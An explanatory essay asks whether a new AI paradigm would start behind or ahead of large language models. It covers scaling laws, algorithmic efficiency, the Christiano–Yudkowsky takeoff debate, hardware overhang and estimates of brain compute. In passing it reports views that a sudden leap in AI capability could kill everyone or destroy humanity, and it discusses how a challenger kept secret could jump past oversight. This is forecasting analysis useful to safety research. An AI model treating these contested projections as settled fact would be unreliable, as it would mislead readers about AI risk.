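# Would a new AI paradigm start ahead of the incumbent or behind it?

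## What counts as a new AI paradigm, and what does it mean to start ahead or behind?

An AI paradigm is a family of methods that share a core learning algorithm and a recipe for improving it. The incumbent, the paradigm that currently gives the best results, is the large language model (LLM), a program that learns first from enormous quantities of text and then from rewards for good answers. Some researchers expect a challenger, a different way of building AI, to displace it one day. They disagree about when, and just as much about the challenger's entry point, which is how it would compare with the best existing systems (the frontier) when people first put it to serious use. It could start below the frontier, level with it, or far above it. People would have time to study a challenger that starts low and climbs, but they may not have time to study one that starts high.

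### The incumbent

An LLM is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. Deep learning means doing this with many layers, so that early layers pick up simple patterns and later layers combine them into complex ones. Most leading LLMs use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism determines which parts of a text matter most for interpreting the rest.

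The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, describes the two main stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns from billions or trillions of examples. When the examples are text, it learns to predict the next word. In post-training, developers refine the network, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In mathematics and programming, they can reward correctness directly. This kind of training has produced "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

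Comparisons between paradigms rely heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The largest runs now probably exceed 10^26 operations, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its training compute, data or size. For compute the usual form is

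error = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, A sets the height of the curve and α sets how steeply it falls. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured α at 0.093 for small transformers. At that value, ten times the compute removes only about a fifth of the error above the floor.

Instead of buying more compute, developers can improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reducing the compute needed to reach a given performance. Algorithmic efficiency has improved quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models to estimate that the compute needed for a fixed performance had halved every eight or nine months since 2012. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a newsletter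 post from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of a tenfold improvement a year when post-training is included. Its 80 per cent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which suggests how poorly this progress can be measured.

"Algorithmic" is also slightly misleading here, because some of the gain comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) use a small-scale test to compare the effects of changes in model design between GPT-2, from 2019, and the later OLMo-2 with the effects of improvements in public training text over roughly the same years. They credit the text with most of the progress, though they call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less. If a new paradigm is trained on cruder text than the incumbent, a comparison between the two will therefore understate how good the newcomer's algorithm is.

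### How new is "new"?

People who say that AI needs a new paradigm can mean anything from a modified transformer to a machine with almost nothing in common with one. The essayist Scott Alexander offers a way to sort these in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He lists the landmarks on the road to today's systems:

- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with more than one layer of adjustable connections
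- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and the LLM
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, and with it chatbots
- 2024: chains of thought and extra computation at the time of use

Alexander treats the list as an evolutionary tree. A current model such as Claude Opus 4.7 shares a recent common ancestor with every other chatbot, but only a very distant one with the other descendants of the multi-layer perceptron. The useful question about a successor is then how far back it branches off.

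A successor that branched off after 2017 would still contain a transformer. Thane Ruthenis, an AI researcher who doubts that LLMs will reach human-level generality, allows for this in *A Bear Case* (2025). He writes that the approach that finally works may be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture" or something "neurosymbolic", meaning a combination of neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. According to Alexander, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly the range of a human mind) may come from deep learning but not from LLMs, which puts the branching point between 2010 and 2017. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a mixture of insights from deep learning and something else.

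The system Steven Byrnes (2025) envisions in *Foom & Doom 1* is even further from current AI. Byrnes holds that the human cortex runs a single, fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out, and that AGI will come from finding it. Such a system might share little with an LLM beyond being some kind of neural network. Alexander guesses, more conservatively, that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too.

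The tree cannot show Marcus's hybrid, which would have two parents, and it doesn't establish which forks are large enough to count as new paradigms. If systems belong to the same paradigm when they share a learning algorithm and a recipe for improvement, the reasoning models of 2024 belong to the incumbent, because they are the same networks with more of the same kind of post-training. Reasonable people could disagree about how to classify a transformer that kept learning from its own experience after release, by some method unlike today's training.

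The expected wait for a new paradigm also depends on the size of the change. Alexander estimates it with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that says something that has lasted T years will last at least another t years with probability T/(T + t). Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the rule gives even odds of another advance of that size within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, it gives even odds within sixteen years and a one-in-four chance within about five. He regards these waiting times as upper bounds, because the number of AI researchers has been growing so fast. A forecast based on a single past interval isn't very reliable, and even a perfect forecast of the date wouldn't tell us whether the new paradigm would start ahead of the incumbent or behind it.

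### Descent is one thing, performance another

Engineers built the first cars by combining other technologies. The horse had been the best means of personal transport until then, but it contributed nothing to the design, so the car was a complete break in terms of descent. Yet a traveller who compared only speed and reliability would have found a car of around 1910 only a little better than a horse.

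A technology's lineage, the chain of designs from which it developed, is thus separate from its performance. A technology can break from earlier designs without performing much better, and a very small change in design could bring an enormous gain in capability. Ruthenis, for example, thinks the winning approach might be no more than a tweak to the LLM, but expects that by default it would kill everyone in less than a year.

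If LeCun is right that LLMs are the wrong branch, their successor will have a different lineage, but it could still start either ahead of LLMs or behind them. Alexander's tree shows only lineage, so we can't infer from an early fork alone how capable the successor will be when it first appears.

### Ahead at what moment?

An invention can be dated from when someone discovers the method, when the wider field first notices it, or when someone first relies on it for serious work. Alexander counts five years from the invention of the transformer to ChatGPT, which he calls its first commercial success, and says that developers spent most of that time scaling up. An assessment of how good transformers were in 2017 would therefore differ greatly from one for 2022.

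Discovery is the earliest of these moments and the least informative about effects on the world, since a new method typically exists at first only as a small experiment. When a method is noticed depends on who is looking, and specialists may follow a line of work for years before investors or governments hear of it. The entry point is the moment of serious use, because from then on the method's performance matters to people outside the laboratory. This choice makes it somewhat less likely that a new method will count as starting behind, since few organisations will rely on a method that performs worse than the one they already have. A challenger can be far behind at discovery and competitive at its entry point, so some apparent disagreements about whether new methods "start behind" are about which moment counts as the start.

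### Ahead on what measure?

Even when the moment of comparison is fixed, we still have to choose a measure. The simplest is the best result at any cost, which compares the strongest system of each kind that anyone has built. A researcher judging the underlying idea will prefer to compare results at equal compute, which removes the incumbent's advantage of size. A buyer cares about the result per dollar, which also depends on how well the method suits existing chips and on whether the money is spent on training or on use. Reasoning models, for instance, use extra computation on every answer. Another measure is the breadth of tasks a system can do, which a single test score doesn't show.

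A challenger can be ahead of the incumbent at equal training compute but behind the incumbent's largest model. Suppose the incumbent scores 40 out of 100 on an exam after 10^22 operations of training, and gains 12.5 points with every tenfold increase in operations. Its largest model, trained with 10^26 operations, scores 90. Suppose also that the challenger's only version, trained with 10^22 operations, scores 60.

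The challenger's best score, regardless of cost, is 30 points below the incumbent's, but at equal compute the challenger is 20 points ahead. The incumbent would need about 4 × 10^23 operations to score 60, so the challenger is about forty times as efficient. If the challenger runs badly on existing chips, however, each of its operations might cost a hundred times as much. The incumbent's developers could then buy 10^24 operations for the price of the challenger's run and score 65, which would put the challenger behind on results per dollar. If the examination covers only algebra, none of these figures measure whether the challenger can do other tasks, such as writing a letter.

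The example leaves open whether the challenger would keep its lead if someone trained it at 10^26 operations. That depends on the slopes of the two scaling laws. Let A₁ and α₁ describe the old method's curve and A₂ and α₂ the new one's, and give both the same floor E. If the old method needs f times as much compute as the new one to reach the same error, then setting the two errors equal gives

f = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

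where C is the compute of the old method. With equal slopes the power of C drops out, and the advantage is the same at every scale. Epoch AI draws this case as a curve that shifts sideways in parallel. If the new curve is steeper, the advantage grows with compute, and below a certain scale f is less than 1. A method of that kind is behind in a small experiment and ahead in a large one.

Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, a leading design for language before 2017) and found that the transformers improved faster as compute increased. To match the transformer's error, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a lenient error threshold and 29 times as much at a stricter one. For the larger training runs typical of 2017, they extrapolate to about 77 times. So there is no single figure for the transformer's lead, even when experimenters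 can test both designs at equal compute.

The numbers are somewhat uncertain because the largest of these transformers was tiny, with about 29 million adjustable weights, and the researchers found very little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs well. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The researchers also raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse than existing ones at small scale but would overtake them at large scale, which small-scale tests alone would not reveal.

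The choice of baseline can distort a comparison as badly as the choice of scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture-of-experts" transformers, which use only part of the network for each input. The series' efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Promoters of a new paradigm can therefore report rapid progress against an obsolete baseline even when the paradigm is not gaining on the best current models.

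Breadth is the hardest of these measures to apply because the incumbent's abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the capabilities of current systems "jagged" because the same model can excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks. A challenger could first beat the frontier on work that LLMs do badly and remain far behind on everything else. Whether that counts as starting ahead depends on how valuable that work is.

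### Two rival answers

On one view, a new paradigm starts out weaker than the incumbent and companies adopt it only once it is better, so frontier performance continues without a jump. Alexander thinks a new paradigm would most likely start "wherever LLMs stop working", with progress continuing at the same rate.

The opposing view is that a much better learning algorithm could start far ahead of everything else, because the computers it needs are already abundant (a hardware overhang). Byrnes expects such an algorithm to appear suddenly. He also expects that, with a thousandth of the compute used to train LLMs in 2022, it could learn from scratch how to build a billion-dollar company.

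## Why would a new method usually start behind?

Ruthenis expects the successor to LLMs to come from a line of research that is out of favour today, but he doesn't expect its first versions to impress anyone. In the discussion under *A Bear Case*, he guessed at how new approaches usually develop. They look promising in theory but work very badly at first. People tinker with prototypes, and the technology becomes commercially viable once it is at least marginally better than the best the old approach can offer. Someone who tracked only the best available performance would see a fairly smooth curve, even though one technology had replaced another.

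Ruthenis called this an instinctive guess, but others have defended much the same reasoning at length. It is a continuity argument with three premises: a new method begins as a poor prototype, the incumbent has years of tuning, data and money behind it, and users switch only once the newcomer is slightly better. If all three hold, frontier performance starts improving faster when the newcomer takes over, but it doesn't jump.

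### The poor prototype and the well-tuned incumbent

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known statement of the first premise in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. By this argument, before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, people will probably have a slightly less intelligent one that already transforms the world.

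Christiano was writing about the arrival of very powerful AI rather than a change of paradigm, and the slightly worse system in his argument need not be an early version of the later one. He clarified this in a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky asked whether he meant to rule out a world-ending prototype with no earlier, highly profitable version that contained 90 per cent of its technology. Christiano said he had no strong view about shared technology, but claimed that whatever the prototype did, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. So a paradigm that did not build on LLMs would fit his claim, provided that LLMs were nearly as capable when it arrived.

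A new paradigm starts behind only if its early versions are weak. The main reason to expect this is that the people who first try an idea rarely have many colleagues, much compute or any record of which settings work. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, summarised Christiano's position in similar terms when the two of them continued the debate with Yudkowsky. In her summary, new things first appear as poor, small-scale prototypes, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane or GPT-1, an early language model from OpenAI. They have a large impact only after a lot of investment and research.

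Yudkowsky pointed out that one missing detail can keep an AI system from working. Some systems start working only after somebody tells their builders about batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals between layers in a range where training is stable. Christiano agreed that individual projects get sudden improvements like this all the time, but he said the best systems in a field don't, because their builders have already made the easy improvements.

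The same imbalance of effort leaves the challenger's developers with easy gains that the incumbent's developers have already used up. Christiano says his view predicts that things are easier to improve when people have spent little money on them. A typical challenger should therefore start well below the incumbent and improve faster. It might also gain some of the incumbent's strength. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on *Foom and Doom 1*, suggests that developers could mix a new paradigm with LLMs or with imitation learning (training on human examples), which would make its arrival more gradual.

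### When people switch

Ordinary customers have little reason to switch to a new method until it has caught up with the incumbent. Investors and research labs can move sooner, because they can see how fast it is improving and fund it based on what they expect it to do in two years.

Christiano allowed that a new competitor with a faster rate of progress could produce a giant win. He said this depends on whether people adopt the new method when it is a big leap forward or when it is still slightly worse than its predecessor, and he was "betting on the latter". Ruthenis expects the switch just after the new method overtakes the old one, while Christiano expects it just before. Either way, the continuity argument predicts that a new method will be far behind when it is discovered and roughly level with the incumbent when it comes into serious use.

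### Two lines on a graph

In a toy model, the incumbent scores 100 + 10t on some test and the challenger scores 20 + 30t, where t is the time in years. The challenger starts 80 points behind and gains 20 points a year on the incumbent, so the two are level at t = 4, with 140 points each. If people always use the better method, the frontier rises by 10 points a year until then and by 30 points a year afterwards, without a jump when they switch.

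Now suppose the challenger improves as before but nobody can use it until t = 6, perhaps because its developers keep it secret or because it won't run reliably until then. It enters at 200, when the incumbent is at 160. The frontier immediately rises by 40 points, which is four years of progress at the incumbent's rate.

| Year | Incumbent | Challenger | Frontier if the challenger is usable throughout | Frontier if the challenger is usable only from year 6 |
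|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 140 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 5 | 150 | 170 | 170 | 150 |
| 6 | 160 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

More generally, if the incumbent improves at rate a, the challenger improves at rate b, and the challenger enters D years after the lines cross, then

jump (in years of incumbent progress) = (b/a − 1) × D

Each year of delay adds two years of incumbent progress to the jump if b is three times a, and nine years if b is ten times a. The speed that lets a challenger catch up therefore also makes a smooth handover harder. In the original example, the challenger spends one year within ten points of the incumbent, from t = 3.5 to t = 4.5. If it gained 100 points a year, it would pass through that band in under three months, and its backers would have to release it within that time to keep the frontier nearly smooth.

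Real progress doesn't follow straight lines, but total progress can still bend upward when a faster-growing part catches up with the rest. Christiano describes total output speeding up fairly quickly once the output of AI systems becomes comparable to that of humans, because the faster-growing part is then large enough to matter.

### A floor without a ceiling

Customers who refuse to switch to a worse product keep a challenger from entering below the frontier, at least on the measures they care about, but they don't keep it from entering far above. A challenger that scores 200 against the incumbent's 160 meets their requirement just as well as one that scores 161. To infer smooth progress from sensible adoption, we also need reasons to think that a barely better version will exist and that somebody will offer it.

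A barely better version can exist only if the challenger improves in small steps. If its score jumped from 20 to 200 when its developers found a missing component, there would never be a version at 140 to adopt. Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often work like this. A nuclear pile's behaviour depends on the neutron multiplication factor, roughly the number of new fissions each fission sets off. At 0.999 the reaction dies away, and at 1.001 it grows until something stops it. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these didn't fly at a lower speed. For the same reason, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a system with 19 of the 20 critical insights should have 95 per cent of the ability.

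Yudkowsky relies most heavily on human evolution. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human "brain tech" but less than a tenth of the human impact on the environment. Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) retells this part of the dispute. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology or science, so large gains were still available from small changes. AI developers, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful all along. Yudkowsky answers that humans weren't selected for building nuclear plants either. Evolution favoured the abilities needed to chip handaxes and outwit rivals, and those abilities turned out to be enough to build nuclear plants too, which suggests that a small change of design can bring competence in many fields at once.

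Alexander became convinced that the comparison is weak evidence. But it does show a limit of Christiano's argument, because he expects smooth progress only on measures that people are working to improve. A new method could progress steadily on all of those measures and still jump suddenly in an ability that nobody was working on.

In the later discussion, Rob Bensinger raised a more basic objection. Whether some much better algorithm exists is a fact about computer science, so he asked why the gradual growth of ships and bridges should be evidence about it. Carl Shulman replied that the record is evidence of how good ideas are distributed. In the technologies explored so far, including computer science, progress hasn't been concentrated in a few enormous advances. He thinks AI progress could accelerate wildly as AI speeds up its own development, but that a secret algorithm with no weaker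 predecessors arriving at the same moment would be a "separate, additional miracle".

Shulman's reply makes a leap unlikely but not impossible. It also depends on the historical record, which needs to be examined separately. According to Alexander, Christiano left the question open too, giving a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

Even a method that improves in small steps can surprise people who seldom test it. Suppose researchers try the model's challenger at t = 2, find that it scores 80 against the incumbent's 120, and don't test it again until t = 5. By then it scores 170 against 150, so the frontier jumps by 20 points, or two years of incumbent progress. A method can improve even while neglected, because chips, data and training techniques keep improving.

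Finally, a new method that starts behind needs funding to improve. Christiano said that a discontinuity depends mainly on how soon people build the first version, and whether they do so before or after it would be "a really really big deal". He thinks they will build it somewhat before that point, and that it will become a bigger deal as they improve it. But a prototype that scores 20 won't become a product that scores 140 unless people with money are paying attention and like what they see, and Yudkowsky doubts that they will be.

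### The predecessor that nobody paid for

In reply to Christiano's first premise, Yudkowsky grants that a slightly worse AI will probably exist before the decisive one, but argues that this may not matter. The weaker system may not produce the exciting result that persuades a board to invest $100 million in scaling. If so, the money goes straight to the better version. People will later be able to identify the precursor, but it won't have given the world a gradual introduction to the more capable system.

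In the toy model, this would keep the challenger's line nearly flat until some result excites investors, after which the line would rise steeply. The harder investors are to impress, the further the challenger has to progress without their help.

Yudkowsky says that advances very often come from places where investment "wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". One of his examples is Bitcoin. No cryptocurrency from a year earlier used 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Another example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind. Companies were spending billions on better software of all kinds, but no other medium-sized team with access to a large company's chips was trying to build a system just like AlphaGo.

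Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's forecast requires a world without such gaps. If the path to AGI contained a secret, somebody could spend $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million. He can imagine AI becoming more like chip manufacturing, where many rivals make small improvements along a known route, but he doesn't accept that as the default.

Christiano answers that people usually invest little where little is at stake. In another session of the debate, with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was five or six years ahead of the trend in Go. He ended with a best guess of about ten, which he agreed was "a lot bigger". But he thought such progress was possible because people had invested so little in playing better Go, and a large lab had taken over the problem from individual programmers. He doesn't expect anyone to take over in the same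 way from an industry with trillions of dollars of accumulated research behind it.

Christiano accepted "innovation" versus "industry" as a description of the disagreement. He thinks innovations start small and become more like industries as they scale up. The Wright Flyer had to get much better before it was important, and he sees this as closely connected to how few people worked on it. By the time aircraft mattered to travel, far more people were improving them.

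Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky and Christiano place AI at different points in this story. Yudkowsky compares the first flight at Kitty Hawk to the arrival of AGI, while Christiano compares it to something like AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012. In Christiano's view, the world is already in the long period of commercial improvement that follows a first flight.

Christiano's answer works best against a sudden leap by an ordinary competitor inside the incumbent paradigm, where thousands of well-paid people are looking for the same improvements. It is weaker against a new paradigm. Yudkowsky observed that a trillion dollars could go into what looks like AI research while the decisive prototype was developed outside that work. Christiano can rule this out only with his further prediction that people will spend heavily on all of the relevant technologies. Total spending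 on AI can't test that prediction, which depends on how much goes to methods that don't yet work well.

Christiano also said what would count against his view. One sign would be if simply enlarging neural networks stopped working and a clever idea then achieved something extraordinary. He would also be very surprised if, within a few years, a clever innovation helped more than spending four times as much on compute, when finding it took little work compared with the effort already put into the problem.

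Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have passed that mark when it was introduced. Christiano first thought it probably wouldn't have. After looking at the translation results in the original paper, he estimated the efficiency gain at about a hundredfold for English to German and tenfold for English to French. He still thought gains this large would not continue, while Yudkowsky expected more of them. The episode shows how easily an expert who follows overall progress can underestimate a large gain in efficiency.

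They disagreed less about how well a new method would perform at first than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky allowed that the first demonstration of a big advance might work only slightly better than existing methods, partly because its inventors could afford less compute than the big players. A couple of years later, with other improvements added, it might be four or ten times as effective for the same compute. This matches the toy model, with the new method starting nearly level with the incumbent and then improving steeply.

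Both also thought established tests might miss the change. Yudkowsky said the decisive technology might bring no big jump on existing tasks but scale much faster on some that were not yet popular. Christiano predicted that no tracked measure would have jumped and the two would still disagree, with Yudkowsky pointing to new applications and Christiano replying that those weren't very valuable.

### Where language models stop

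Alexander's forecast that a new paradigm will begin where LLMs stop depends more on AI companies' choices than on customers'. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that past paradigms proved useful when the old one could no longer turn scale into results efficiently. LLMs still can, so the leading companies don't need an alternative and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have, after which scaling will continue from where it left off.

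In the toy model, the incumbent would level off at, say, 140, and a replacement would soon continue from there at ten points a year. It isn't clear why the replacement should start at 140. If companies have avoided the alternatives until then, they won't have been building weak versions, testing them regularly or paying for small improvements. The replacement might enter serious development at 60, and the frontier would stay flat while it caught up. It might also reach 200 soon after someone first tried it at full size. Alexander's forecast is a reasonable middle guess, but the companies' incentives give no particular reason to expect it over the other two outcomes.

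His remarks about compute make the upper case easier to imagine. Because the industry has already scaled up, a company that bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. If this let the challenger gain 30 points a month instead of 30 a year, it would climb from 20 to the incumbent's level in about twelve weeks. Each month of delay after that would add nearly three years of incumbent progress to the jump. The challenger's first versions would still be poor, but few people outside the company would have time to see them.

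## How could abundant hardware let a better algorithm start ahead?

A company can give a new algorithm enormous computing power within weeks only if the chips already exist. The AI industry keeps buying chips for LLMs whether or not anyone is close to a better method, so the hardware may already be in place when somebody finds one. Byrnes relies on this "hardware overhang". AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, points out in *Hardware overhang* (2018) that there could then be a great many powerful systems almost as soon as there is one. But if the software comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI will be expensive and therefore rare.

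People use the word "overhang" loosely. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests defining it as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A commenter suggested a meaning that fits new paradigms better, that we may be one or a few easy insights away from building AGI with much less compute than the largest runs so far.

### When the algorithm comes last

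Suppose AGI needs a certain amount of computing power and an algorithm that nobody has found. Chips become powerful enough twenty years before someone finds the algorithm. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, the finder can afford about a thousand times what the algorithm needs. They can use the extra computing power to train a larger version, run it faster, or run a thousand copies. Salamon (2011) stressed speed and copying, which biological minds can't match because they run at a fixed rate.

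Shulman and Sandberg (2010) turned this into an argument about timing in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, responding to researchers such as Hans Moravec who expected cheap computing power to bring human-level software within about two decades. Sandberg wrote in his summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that the link between hardware and AI performance is weak in many fields. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. The bottleneck might therefore be rare insights, which extra researchers can't speed up much.

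If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the hardware its builders can afford. They will have little left to run copies, and further growth will depend on new chips. If software is the bottleneck, chips will have been powerful enough long before the AI is built, and its builders can run many copies immediately. Sandberg concluded that pessimists about software should expect AI to arrive late and then improve very sharply, and that a late but smooth arrival seemed hard to defend.

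That conclusion depends on the software arriving more or less complete. If weak versions come first and people run them on large computers, those versions use the spare capacity. The 2010 argument gives no reason to expect either pattern over the other.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). His formula for the speed of improvement is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

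where optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Hardware overhang lowers recalcitrance, because the builders can improve the system simply by giving it more chips. Bostrom also described an extreme case in which one missing insight delays human-level AI for a long time. When somebody finds it, the AI might go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

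Some people argue that developers should hurry so that chips don't pile up. Byrnes quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, making a version of this argument in 2023. The online material for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rejects the argument, partly because intelligence probably has thresholds. Developers could use every chip for LLMs and still find an algorithm that did much more with the same chips.

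### The cortex as an existence proof

Byrnes thinks such an algorithm exists because people have one in their brains. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the human cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, whose connections start out random. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in a small genome, and Byrnes, like Yudkowsky, stresses how little evolution changed between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to this design.

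From this he infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in very profitable technologies are rare, but says that a simple idea can still be hard to find. For instance, nobody has proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a million-dollar prize, and the proof might look elegant once found. In an early-2026 interview with Liron Shapira, he still expected a new paradigm, although he admitted that LLMs had become more powerful than he would have guessed.

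The brain proves that some physical system can learn all this in a couple of decades, but it is less clear whether its algorithm differs much from those in use. One commenter on Byrnes's essay cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning researchers have already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter also points out that several alternatives to the transformer match it without substantially beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale.

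A commenter on Byrnes's earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), cites brain recordings in which language areas appear to compute something similar to what LLMs compute. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment. Suppose the visual cortex were a convolutional network, which applies the same feature detectors across the whole image, but scientists knew only networks that connect every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. They would find similar features in similar layers and wrongly conclude that the brain used that design. Two systems can thus learn similar features by quite different methods.

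The brain's clearest advantage is that it needs less data. The commenter estimates that the brain's language areas use 10^21 to 10^22 operations in learning, while GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, used 3 × 10^23 and almost a thousand times as much language data. He attributes the difference in data to size, because a larger network can learn more from each example and the brain resembles a very large network trained on little data. If he is right, the brain's need for less data isn't evidence that it uses an algorithm we haven't discovered. Byrnes estimates that GPT-3, once trained, gets about ten times as much "thinking" out of each operation as the brain does. His argument therefore depends on how the brain learns and works out unfamiliar things.

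We also can't infer much from the cortex about whether early versions of a brain-like AI would be weak. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that evolution works in small steps, so each of the brain's innovations must have been useful by itself. Another replies that engineers may not follow the same path. Steam engines developed from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

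### How much computing does a brain do?

Byrnes guesses that human-level AI running at human speed will need about one consumer gaming graphics card, even to train it from scratch. For comparison with LLMs, he uses GPT-4. Training it took about 2 × 10^25 operations, mostly in 2022, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22.

His reasoning starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of Carlsmith's methods counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between brain cells:

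operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Carlsmith used 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 signals a second per synapse, and 1 to 100 operations per signal. Multiplying the low values gives 10^13 operations a second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17. Byrnes prefers the low values for synapses and operations per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second.

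Byrnes then allows for the difference between running an algorithm and simulating the machine that runs it. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, which takes far longer. One programmer's perfectly faithful emulator of a 1990 Super Nintendo struggled on a 3-gigahertz computer, while rougher emulators had run the same games on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes thinks that programmers who understood the brain's algorithm might save a factor of about 100 over simulating its cells, though he says he gives no justification for this. He treats 10^14 operations a second as a very conservative upper bound on the computation needed. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card on sale when he wrote, performs about 8.3 × 10^13. He gave a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer with this card could run a human-level AI.

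Other estimates are much higher. A commenter on the 2023 essay accepts 10^14 signals a second but says that a graphics card can't process them efficiently. Each brain cell connects to few of the others, but these chips reach their top speed only when they multiply full grids of numbers, so a card would have to process all the missing connections as zeros. He assumes at least ten times as many connections, updated a hundred times a second, which gives 10^17. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 for running a human-level AI five years after its first demonstration, though Byrnes suspects that they were asked about a lower level of intelligence than he has in mind.

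Because of this disagreement, it was unclear a few years ago whether an overhang existed. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017, last updated in 2020) estimated a 30 per cent chance that hardware had already matched the brain's computing power at a similar cost, and a 25 per cent chance that it would do so only after 2040.

### What a lifetime of computing costs

A brain that performs 10^14 operations a second would use about 6 × 10^22 operations in its first twenty years, or about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* suggests a rougher, higher figure of 3 × 10^23 for a human lifetime. He estimated that that much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years.

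For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. The table shows how many twenty-year "lifetimes" would fit into a training run of that size.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Operations in 20 years | Lifetimes in a run of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's method, low end | 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 80,000 |
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 | 8,000 |
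| Commenter's lifetime figure | 5 × 10^14 (implied) | 3 × 10^23 | 1,700 |
| Carlsmith's method, high end | 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 8 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^26 | 2.6 |

The ratio is probably higher by now. If the largest training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, a run one year after Grok 4 would use 2.5 × 10^27 operations, or more than 8,000 lifetimes on the commenter's figure. The commenter's figure for one lifetime also equals the training compute of GPT-3. If it is right, AI companies have had enough hardware for a human lifetime of computation since about 2020, but have lacked an algorithm that learns as much from it as a person does.

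Running many copies would multiply the effect. A computing cluster that finished a run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days would perform about 6 × 10^19 operations a second. It could then run about 580,000 minds at human speed if each needed 10^14 operations a second, which is Byrnes's figure, or about 580 if each needed 10^17.

There could be an overhang even if Byrnes is badly wrong about gaming cards. If such an AI needed 10^17 operations a second, no home computer could run it, but a large company could train one and run hundreds of copies. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of people and groups to be able to train superintelligence once the method is known, whereas at this higher figure only organisations with big data centres could.

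His claim about training on a single card is also less plausible than it sounds. A card performing 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second would take seven and a half years to complete 2 × 10^22 operations. Low-precision arithmetic could in principle cut that to about eight months, which is closer to the "many months" he has in mind for someone with only one card. He expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips, which would take a little over three weeks at 10^15 operations a second each.

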